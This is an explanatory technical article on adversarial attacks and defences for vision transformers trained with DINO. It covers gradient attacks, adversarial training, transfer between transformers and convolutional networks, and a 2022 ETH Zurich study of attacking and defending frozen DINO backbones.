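# Adversarial attacks and defences in vision transformers trained with DINO

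## What DINO training is and how an adversarial attack works

DINO is a method for training image models without labels. Researchers at Facebook AI Research, Inria and Sorbonne University introduced it in 2021, and Meta followed it with DINOv2 in 2023 and DINOv3 in 2025. Most of the resulting models are vision transformers (ViTs), neural networks that split an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another using an operation called attention. Most users keep the pretrained network, called the backbone, unchanged as a general source of image features. They then train a small network, called the head, on those features for their own task, such as naming the main object in a photograph or estimating the distance to each point in it.

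An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, computed to make a network get that input wrong. On images the change can be too faint to see. Researchers have known of the effect since 2013, and no general defence exists. It matters more for a backbone than for a single-purpose model, because every application built on the backbone shares its weaknesses. Caron, Touvron and colleagues found in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) that the attention maps of ViTs trained with DINO follow the outlines of objects, which gave some reason to hope that these models would resist attacks better.

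### From patches to an answer

The transformer was originally designed to process text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, fed it pieces of images in place of words. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels splits into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch and starts from the same learned value for every image.

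These 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The last layer outputs a class token, which summarises the whole image, and 196 patch tokens, which describe the patches in context. Because attention connects all the patches from the first layer on, a change to any pixel can affect every output vector.

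A model's name gives its size and patch width. ViT-S/16 has 12 layers, vectors of length 384 and 21 million parameters; ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 85 million parameters. ViT-L has 24 layers and about 307 million parameters. Smaller patches make longer sequences, so a "/8" model turns the same image into 785 vectors.

For classification, the head is often a single linear layer. It computes $s = Wz + b$ from the class token $z$, giving one score, called a logit, for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. The backbone is frozen if its weights stay fixed while $W$ and $b$ are trained. With a linear head on a frozen ViT-S/16, Caron and colleagues reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 79.8% for a network of the same size trained with labels. Both figures are clean accuracy, which is accuracy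 on unaltered images.

Other tasks use other parts of the output. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) applied a linear layer to the patch tokens to label every region of an image, and joined the class token to each patch token to estimate depth. An attack that ruins the class token may therefore do less harm to a task that relies on the patch tokens.

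### The DINO loss

DINO trains a network, called the student, without labels. The training targets come from a second network, called the teacher, which has the same architecture but different weights.

Each training step starts with random views of an image. Two are global crops of 224 × 224 pixels, which typically cover more than half of the original, and several are local crops of 96 × 96 pixels, which cover less than half. Random colour changes, blur and solarisation (an inversion of bright pixels) also alter the views. The student processes all the views, while the teacher processes only the global ones.

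A projection head, which users discard after training, turns each network's class token into $K$ numbers. Write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the outputs of student and teacher. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(g_s(x)^{(i)}/\tau_s)}{\sum_k \exp(g_s(x)^{(k)}/\tau_s)}, \qquad P_t(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp((g_t(x)^{(i)}-c^{(i)})/\tau_t)}{\sum_k \exp((g_t(x)^{(k)}-c^{(k)})/\tau_t)}$$

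The $K$ outputs work like classes that nobody has named. The temperatures $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$ control how peaked the probabilities are, and $c$ is a correction to which the discussion of collapse below returns. For one pair of views, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$H(P_t(x), P_s(x')) = -\sum_i P_t(x)^{(i)} \log P_s(x')^{(i)},$$

and the full loss adds this up over every global view $x$ for the teacher and every different view $x'$ for the student. A student that receives a crop of a dog's ear thus has to produce the output that the teacher produces for most of the dog.

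Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1, so early in training each update moves the teacher 0.4% of the way towards the student. This slow update is essential. When Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights directly into the teacher instead, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the features scored 0.1% on ImageNet, which is chance level, compared with 72.8% using the moving average. They also found that the teacher stayed more accurate than the student throughout training, which they attributed to the averaging.

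The student and teacher could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image. This is called collapse, and DINO prevents it with two operations on the teacher's output. Centring subtracts $c$, a running average of past teacher outputs, so that no single one of the $K$ outputs can dominate. Sharpening keeps the teacher's temperature, which rises from 0.04 to 0.07, below the student's 0.1. If two outputs differ by 0.1, the larger is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 0.1, and about 12 times as probable at 0.04. The two operations have opposite effects, since centring alone lets the output drift to uniform probabilities and sharpening alone lets one output dominate. In experiments, removing either operation made training collapse.

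### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 added

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) kept the image-level loss and added a patch-level loss from an earlier method, iBOT. The student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Another term, the KoLeo regulariser, spreads out the features of different images within a batch, and Sinkhorn-Knopp batch normalisation replaces centring. The researchers trained one large model, then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) scaled up this recipe, but the patch tokens lost local detail during long training. To counter this, it added Gram anchoring, which keeps the pairwise similarities between patch tokens close to those in an earlier copy of the model.

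Register tokens came between these two releases. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had roughly ten times the usual norm. These tokens appeared in uniform background areas and held little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole image, as if the network had reused them for temporary storage. The original DINO models did not show the effect, and among DINOv2 models only ViT-L and larger ones did. The researchers added a few learnable vectors, called registers, to the input sequence and discarded them at the output. After retraining, the outliers were gone. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) mimicked registers without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

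| | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Training images | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 142 million | 1,689 million, plus smaller selected sets |
| Largest model | 85 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Patch width in pixels | 16 or 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Register tokens | none | none at first, four in a later version | four |

### The perturbation budget

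An attack counts only if the image stays nearly the same, so researchers limit the change in advance. The usual limit is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most by which any pixel value may move:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The attack may change every value in the image by up to $\epsilon$. The largest change to any single value is the $L_\infty$ distance between the original and altered images. A natural unit for $\epsilon$ is 1/255 of the pixel range, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

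Many papers use a scale from 0 to 1 instead. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) uses budgets of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1, which are about 0.26, 7.7 and 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The researchers saw no visible trace of the attack at the smallest budget, small artefacts at the middle one and pronounced artefacts at the largest. The smallest budget is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary file would remove the whole attack through rounding. Such an attack works only if the attacker can pass unrounded numbers to the network.

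The conversion also depends on the scale of the network's input. In the best-known illustration of an adversarial attack, a network labels a panda as a gibbon after a change with $\epsilon = 0.007$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 0.007 matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after this network's conversion of pixels to real numbers. The budget was therefore about 1/255, whereas 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be 1.8/255.

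### How invisible changes add up

The same paper gives a simple argument for why such small steps can matter. Suppose a model computes a score $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker raises the score as far as the budget allows by adding $\epsilon$ to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from each pixel with a negative weight. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have mean absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

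Now put in the numbers for an ordinary image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the mean absolute weight be 0.001, so that no single pixel matters much. A budget of 8/255 shifts the score by

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

If the score is the log-odds between two classes, a shift of 4.7 is enough to take a model from 91% confidence in the right class to 91% confidence in the wrong one. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight has size 0.001 and each pixel value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the changes largely cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than 4.7.

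Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a similarly linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found evidence against it, with more non-linearity along the direction of an attack than along a random direction. The sum above is still a reasonable illustration of how tiny changes accumulate, but it shouldn't be taken as an explanation of what happens inside a ViT.

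### The standard attacks

For a deep network the attacker replaces the weights $w$ by a gradient. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker runs the same computation through head and backbone down to the pixels, and learns in which direction each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one full step in that direction:

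$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On a linear model this step is the worst possible change. On a curved loss surface it can overshoot or head the wrong way, and projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips every pixel value back into the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Kowalczuk and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255, which are typical settings. The steps add up to five times the budget, so the search has ample room to change direction. Both formulas describe task attacks, which raise the error of a particular head. An attacker without a task or a label can replace $L$ with the distance between clean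 and altered features, which gives a feature attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The most widely used version measures the change $\delta$ by its Euclidean length ($L_2$), and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

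$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $t$ is the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The function $f$ stops falling once class $t$ leads all the others by a margin $\kappa$. A larger $c$ puts more weight on success relative to keeping the change small, so the attacker searches for the $c$ that gives the smallest successful change.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For FGSM or PGD, it means little without the attack's budget, which is the largest change the attack may make to an image. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, so a robust accuracy near zero is expected, and the size of the change is more informative. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of at most 1/255.

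Robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which had full access to the defended networks, succeeded every time.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

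$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the most harm an attacker can do within the budget, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep this harm small. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with PGD and recomputes the attacked images as the model changes. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

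If the loss were small at the true maximum, no change within the budget could fool the model, but PGD isn't guaranteed to find that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested networks much smaller than a ViT with a billion parameters, using handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs.

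Unlike this formula, the DINO loss has no inner maximum. It is an average over random views, and it falls when the features stay stable under random crops, blur and colour changes. The terms that DINOv2 and DINOv3 added do not search for harmful changes either. In the linear example, a model's output could be almost perfectly stable under random noise and still change a lot when the one pattern that lines up with its weights is added to the input.

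In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training protected digit classifiers far better than training with random noise. They attacked the classifiers using white-box FGSM with a budget of about 64/255, which is large but leaves the digits legible. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training with FGSM reduced it to 17.9%. The result does not carry over directly to DINO, whose augmentations are much larger and more structured than pixel noise, but it is a reason not to assume without evidence that random augmentation alone provides robustness.

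### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. This is a realistic assumption for the DINO backbone, which anyone can download, but a company may train its own head and keep it private. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target model. The attacker computes the change on a substitute model and applies it to the target, which often fails on the same images. In the digit experiment, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the attacked images computed on the ordinary network, compared with 17.9% under a white-box attack with the same budget. One-step FGSM had evidently missed some harmful changes within that budget, which is a good reason to distrust robustness claims based on FGSM alone.

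An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. If a defence cleans each image before the backbone processes it, an attack that computes gradients through the backbone but ignores the cleaning step is not adaptive, even though it uses every weight in the model. Even a cleaning step with no usable gradient gives little protection, because the attacker can apply it to the image and then compute the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. If a defence relies on randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

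In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to test thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had already reported adaptive attacks. They circumvented all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. They found no single strategy that would have worked against every defence, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

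## The 2022 ETH Zurich study: attacking DINO transformers

About a year after DINO's release, Rando and three colleagues at ETH Zurich presented the first study of adversarial attacks on DINO transformers used as classifiers. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues had already attacked a DINO model in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), but they targeted only its ability to outline objects. The Zurich group wanted to know whether features learned without labels resist attacks better than features learned with them. In the second half of the study, they tried to defend a frozen backbone. The study predates DINOv2, so its results cover only first-generation DINO models.

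Earlier studies of vision transformers (ViTs) trained with labels disagreed about whether these models were more robust than convolutional networks, an older type of image model that builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found ViTs more robust under both white-box and transfer attacks. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found no advantage under white-box attack. They ran PGD with a budget of 15.8/255 against three ViTs and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using images that each model had classified correctly, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for all seven.

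### White-box results

Rando and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers: a ViT-S/16 and a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, and a ResNet-50 convolutional network. White-box PGD with a budget of 7.7/255 reduced both DINO models to 0.0% accuracy and the supervised ViT-B/16 to 0.7%.

| White-box attack | Budget | DINO ViT-B/16 | Supervised ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
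| PGD | 0.26/255 | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| PGD | 7.7/255 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| FGSM | 7.7/255 | 1.8% | 17.3% |

At 7.7/255, which is close to the usual budget in this field, PGD reduces accuracy almost to zero, leaving little basis for comparing the models. The supervised model still classifies 0.7% of images correctly, but a longer attack might have made it misclassify those too.

At 0.26/255, the DINO model kept 9.1 points more accuracy. This advantage matters only against an attacker who can supply unrounded pixel values, but it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The paper gives its sample size as 3,000 images in one place and as the whole ImageNet validation set of 50,000 in another, but even with 3,000 images the standard error of the gap would be only about 1.3 points. The discrepancy matters more for the smallest figures, since 0.7% could mean 21 images or 350.

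It is harder to say whether DINO training caused the gap, because the two ViT-B/16 models may differ in other ways. The paper cites Hugging Face's software library, a common source of pretrained transformers. The library's standard model of this size, *vit base patch16 224*, was trained on 14 million labelled images in 21,843 classes and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If the Zurich group used it, their supervised model had seen about eleven times as many images as the DINO model. The heads may differ as well. Fine-tuning normally trains the backbone and head together, whereas the usual DINO classifier adds a separately trained linear head to a frozen backbone. A cleaner experiment would train the same ViT-B/16 on the same images, once with labels and once with DINO, and then fit the same kind of head to both. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning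 in Vision* (2025) later compared DINO with several other label-free methods at small budgets.

Rando and colleagues concluded that DINO features do not differ significantly in robustness from those of supervised ViTs or convolutional networks. This conclusion is fair at 7.7/255, where the models fail almost completely. At 0.26/255, however, these two particular models clearly differ in robustness, and the cause is unresolved.

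### Why one-step attacks mislead

The ranking reverses under FGSM, where the supervised ViT scored 17.3% and the DINO model 1.8%. This gap does not show that training with labels makes a ViT much more robust, because PGD with the same budget cut the supervised model to 0.7%. For nearly all the images that survived FGSM, a harmful change existed within the budget, but FGSM's single step did not find it.

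This problem is even clearer with the ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 8.0% to 24.3% as the FGSM budget grew. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget still permits every change that a smaller one allowed. FGSM can do worse with a larger budget because its single step always uses the whole budget, and so may overshoot the changes that cause an error.

The DINO ViT-S/16 showed the same effect more weakly. In a nine-class task built from ImageNet, without any defence, its accuracy under white-box FGSM was 90.3% at 0.26/255, 1.5% at 7.7/255 and 3.1% at 25.5/255. Under PGD, it was 89.2%, 0.0% and 0.0%. The two attacks gave similar accuracies at the smallest budget, as expected if the loss is almost linear over so short a distance. This is some reason to trust the comparison at 0.26/255 more than the FGSM comparison at 7.7/255.

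Mahmood and colleagues recorded a more extreme case in BiT-M-R152x4, a large convolutional ResNet variant. In white-box attacks with a budget of 15.8/255, it kept 60.9% of its correct ImageNet answers under FGSM and none under PGD. It would have seemed the most robust of the seven models if tested with FGSM alone.

### Gradients hidden by attention

PGD also depends on gradients, and attention can make part of the gradient vanish. A transformer computes its attention weights with a softmax. If $z_i$ is the score that says how well token $i$ matches the token being updated, the weights and their derivatives are

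$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial z_j} = a_i\,(\delta_{ij} - a_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. When one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost 1 and the others are almost 0, so every derivative is close to 0. The gradient then gives the attacker almost no information about how to redirect the attention. With a gap of 10 between the two highest scores, the second weight is already below 0.00005. With a gap above about 104, the exponential is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number and the computer stores exactly zero, which is called underflow.

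*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reported the milder form of this problem in pretrained ViTs. Gradients through the attention weights were often much smaller than those through the value vectors, which hold the content that attention mixes. Standard attacks therefore mainly alter the content and have little effect on the attention pattern. Attacks whose loss targeted the attention weights were stronger against both image classifiers and an object detector.

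Jain and Dutta (2024) studied underflow in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. In the last layer of a normally trained ViT-B/16, they found that the two highest attention scores differed by hundreds for some images. They then scaled down the scores before computing the attack, choosing a separate factor for each attention layer. Their main tests used a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. With a white-box budget of 8/255, the rescaling lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0% under 100-step PGD and from 66.5% to 61.0% under FGSM. Ordinary PGD was still less effective than the rescaled version when run for 1,000 steps.

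Part of that drop may have occurred because the rescaling made the model itself a little less robust, as well as exposing gradients that had been hidden. According to the *Supplementary* by Jain and Dutta (2024), the attacker receives the model after the rescaling, with the new factors fixed. The rescaled network computes a slightly different function from the original, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed from 87.4% to 87.3%.

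This does not affect the DINO results at 7.7/255, because PGD had already reduced the models' accuracy to zero. At 0.26/255, hidden gradients could have raised the two ViT-B/16 figures above their true values, perhaps by different amounts. The effect Jain and Dutta measured is too small to erase the 9.1-point gap. However, they measured it in adversarially trained models at a much larger budget, so its size could differ in ordinary DINO models.

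### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

Rando and colleagues also ran transfer attacks and concluded that self-supervision makes attacks transfer better between ViTs and convolutional networks. If so, the public DINO models would be useful for attacking private systems of unknown design.

Supervised models provide the baseline for judging this claim. Mahmood and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet models, chose 1,000 images that both classified correctly, and counted how many adversarial images computed on the first model also fooled the second. They ran FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum, all at 15.8/255, and kept the highest rate. The paper's description of its table contradicts the caption about which model the images were computed on. The reading below follows the caption because the paper's worked example agrees with it.

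| Source of the attack | Target ViT-B/16 | Target ViT-L/16 | Target ResNet-50 | Target ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 89.4% | – |

Attacks transferred easily between models of the same type but much less well across types. Attacks generated on ViTs transferred better to ResNets than attacks generated on ResNets did to ViTs. A high transfer rate from a DINO transformer to a ResNet-50 would therefore be hard to interpret without the rate from a supervised ViT for comparison.

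Low transfer suggested a possible defence, picking at random between a ViT and a convolutional network for each image. Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks computed on a ViT-L/16 fooled the convolutional network paired with it only 26.3% of the time. But a white-box attacker who combined the gradients of both models, and weighted the transformer's gradient by its attention map, succeeded 91.8% of the time.

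Naseer and colleagues then questioned whether transfer from ViTs was as low as it seemed. A standard attack uses only the class token from the last layer. They instead applied the model's classifier to the class token from every layer and attacked all of these predictions together. Because the classifier had not been trained on tokens from earlier layers, they also trained a small module for each layer to adapt its tokens, with the rest of the network frozen. The next table gives the share of 5,000 ImageNet images on which an attack computed on DeiT-B, a supervised ViT with 86 million parameters, changed the prediction of a ResNet-152. Every attack had a budget of 16/255 and did not use the ResNet's weights.

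| Attack computed on DeiT-B | Standard version | All layers, with adapted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.6% | 45.7% |
| PGD | 25.6% | 49.1% |
| PGD-style attack with momentum | 44.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, with random image transformations | 59.1% | 84.9% |

With the source, target and budget fixed, the success rate ranges from 25.6% to 84.9% depending on the attack. Standard PGD transferred less well than FGSM, although PGD is usually a much stronger white-box attack. Low transfer from one attack is therefore weak evidence that two models have different vulnerabilities.

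Naseer and colleagues used DINO only as a target. They used its attention maps to outline objects and measured the overlap with the correct outlines. Attacks computed on supervised classifiers reduced the overlap score from 42.7 to between 31.0 and 32.5. The improved attack lowered the score by at most one point more than the standard version did. The researchers called DINO the more robust of the two non-classification models they tested, but the other was an object detector with a different performance measure, so the two declines are hard to compare.

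Attacks transfer well between DINO models. In the Zurich group's nine-class task, PGD perturbations computed on the DINO ViT-B/16 with a budget of 7.7/255 cut the accuracy of an undefended DINO ViT-S/16 from 97.3% to 7.7%. Supervised ViTs also share most of their weaknesses (see the first transfer table), so this result does not need an explanation specific to DINO.

Testing their claim about transfer between architectures requires a narrower comparison of the DINO ViT-B/16 with the supervised ViT-B/16, first as sources with the ResNet-50 as target, and then as targets with the ResNet-50 as source. More transfer from DINO to the ResNet would make DINO a better tool for attackers, while more transfer from the ResNet to DINO would make DINO easier to attack. In both directions, possible differences in pretraining data and head confound the comparison, as they do in the white-box tests.

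When the ViTs are the sources, differences in attack strength also make transfer hard to interpret. White-box FGSM at 7.7/255 worked much better on the DINO ViT-B/16 than on the supervised one, which suggests that the DINO model's gradients were easier to use. That alone could explain better transfer, even if DINO features are no closer to those of a convolutional network. Attributing better transfer to the lack of labels would require attacks of equal strength on both sources and more than one convolutional target. The 2022 evidence is too limited to support a general claim about self-supervision.

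Later work supports the practical worry. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts the features of DINO and of MAE, another model trained without labels. The attack transferred to models of various architectures better than earlier leading methods. DINO features are evidently useful to an attacker who cannot see the target model. Because the attack method was also new, the result does not show how much of the gain came from training without labels.

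### What the attacks do to the features

Rando and colleagues also used a two-dimensional UMAP plot to study how attacks move images in DINO's feature space. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours among the original features, which have 384 dimensions in a ViT-S, then arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. If attacked and clean images form separate clusters, they probably have few close neighbours in common. The plot is useful for noticing patterns but is weak evidence for them, because the distance between clusters has no fixed scale and the layout can change with the settings. Two groups that overlap on the plane may still be easy to separate using all 384 dimensions.

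For the defence half of the study, the group trained classifiers on the full features to detect attacks, which provides a firmer test. These experiments used the DINO ViT-S/16, the nine-class task and white-box PGD against the undefended model. A detector trained on attacks at 7.7/255 distinguished attacked images from clean ones with 99.5% accuracy. At 0.26/255, even a detector trained on attacks of that size reached only 58.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Large-budget attacks evidently push the features into regions that clean images rarely occupy, while the smallest attacks produce features that are hard to distinguish from clean ones.

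A linear head could also still separate the attacked features by class. An ordinary linear head scored 97.5% on clean images and 0.0% on images attacked at 7.7/255. A linear head trained on those attacked images scored 99.9% on attacked images and 0.6% on clean ones, far below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. It also scored 99.3% on images attacked at 25.5/255 but only 2.2% at 0.26/255, so the two larger budgets must move the features in similar ways.

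The backbone may still recognise the object, with only the original head fooled. Alternatively, the second head may have learned to detect a trace of the label left by the attack. The attacker used the correct label to compute each change, so such a trace would appear in the attacked features if dog images were all changed in one similar way and cat images in another. A feature attack, which uses no label, would help to separate these explanations. If a new head could still sort the attacked images by class, the information would have to come from the image.

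## The 2022 ETH Zurich study: defending a frozen DINO backbone

In the second half of their study, Rando and colleagues kept the DINO backbone frozen and tried to protect a classifier by changing only its head. They did this because adversarial training of a whole transformer takes a lot of computation, and they ran their experiments on a single graphics card. A defence confined to the head would let anyone who downloads DINO protect their own application without retraining the backbone.

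The classifier was a DINO ViT-S/16 with a linear head. The head received the class tokens from the last four layers, joined into one vector of 4 × 384 = 1,536 numbers. It sorted ImageNet photographs into nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The researchers used 93,600 images for training and 3,600 for testing, with equal numbers of each kind. Accuracy on clean images was 97.3%. The task is easier than the usual 1,000-class task because confusing two breeds of dog doesn't count as an error, so an attacker has to make the model mistake a dog for a different kind of animal.

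### Adversarial training of the head alone

The researchers first tried standard adversarial training with PGD, updating only the weights of the head. A linear head did not generalise well, so they replaced it with a network that had three hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 units. This network had about 5.8 million weights, compared with 21 million in the backbone. After five passes over the training data, the method worked for small perturbation budgets, but accuracy collapsed as the budget grew.

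The ordinary linear head already withstood white-box PGD at 0.26/255 on most images, so success at the smallest budgets is a smaller improvement than it appears. Freezing the backbone also saves only limited computation, mainly that of updating its weights, because PGD still has to run through the whole backbone at every step.

There is a simple reason why a head may be unable to help at larger budgets. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the backbone computes for an image $x$. An attacker who starts from $x$ can produce any feature vector in the set

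$$S_\epsilon(x) = \{\phi(x') : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon\}$$

Suppose that $x_1$ shows a dog, $x_2$ shows a cat, and some vector $z$ belongs to both $S_\epsilon(x_1)$ and $S_\epsilon(x_2)$. The head can give $z$ only one label, so an attacker can cause an error on at least one of the two images. No head can be robust on both, regardless of its size or training time. At small budgets, the two sets may be far enough apart for a head to separate them, but once they overlap, only a change to the backbone can do so.

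Rando and colleagues gave a similar explanation and supported it with a UMAP plot in which attacked images from different classes were mixed together. The plot cannot prove that the sets overlap. The short training may also have contributed to the collapse.

An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more direct, although it did not involve DINO. One of the thirteen defences they broke in 2020 built its CIFAR-10 classifier on fixed features from VGG, an older convolutional network. For each image, they chose a clean image $x_t$ of another class, then altered the original by at most 8/255 to minimise $\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the two images' feature vectors. This white-box attack succeeded every time, even though the defence also included a detector. However the classifier used the features, the attacker could make them close enough to those of a different class.

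### Training on attacks computed in advance

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacks change along with the model. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) instead computed attacks on other models with fixed weights and mixed the attacked images into the training data. They wanted to fix a failure of adversarial training with fast single-step attacks. They explain that the loss surface can become sharply curved close to the training images, so that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful change. Training then produces weak attacks, and the model never learns to resist strong ones.

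This failure concerned single-step attacks, but Rando and colleagues cited it as a problem of adversarial training in general, and they used multi-step PGD. The robustness the 2018 paper reported on ImageNet was against black-box attacks. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that R+FGSM, which adds a random step before FGSM, can still defeat the method.

The study's "ensemble" was a single surrogate model that stood in for the target model and solved the same nine-class task. The researchers attacked the surrogate with PGD and trained the new head on a random mixture of clean and attacked images. They trained three heads, one for each of their three attack budgets. This takes much less computation than adversarial training because the attacked images never change and need to be computed only once.

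### A detector and two heads

The researchers' third defence, which they called an ensemble of specialised networks, builds on the separation between clean and attacked images in their earlier UMAP plot. They trained a linear detector on the 1,536 features to tell attacked images from clean ones, and a linear head on attacked images alone, using the correct labels. If the detector puts the probability of an attack above 50%, this adversarial head classifies the image. Otherwise the original head does. Most detectors only flag attacked images, but this system also tries to classify them correctly.

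The table gives accuracy on the nine-class task for both defences that use precomputed attacks. Each defence appears three times, with the budget of its training attacks in the heading. The researchers computed the transfer attack on a DINO ViT-B/16 and all other attacks with white-box access to the undefended ViT-S/16 classifier. No attack used the weights of a defended head or detector.

| Attack | No defence | Ensemble training, 0.26/255 | Ensemble training, 7.7/255 | Ensemble training, 25.5/255 | Detector and two heads, 0.26/255 | Detector and two heads, 7.7/255 | Detector and two heads, 25.5/255 |
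|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 97.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| PGD, 0.26/255 | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| PGD, 7.7/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 90.1% | 1.1% | 99.5% | 62.6% |
| PGD, 25.5/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 1.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
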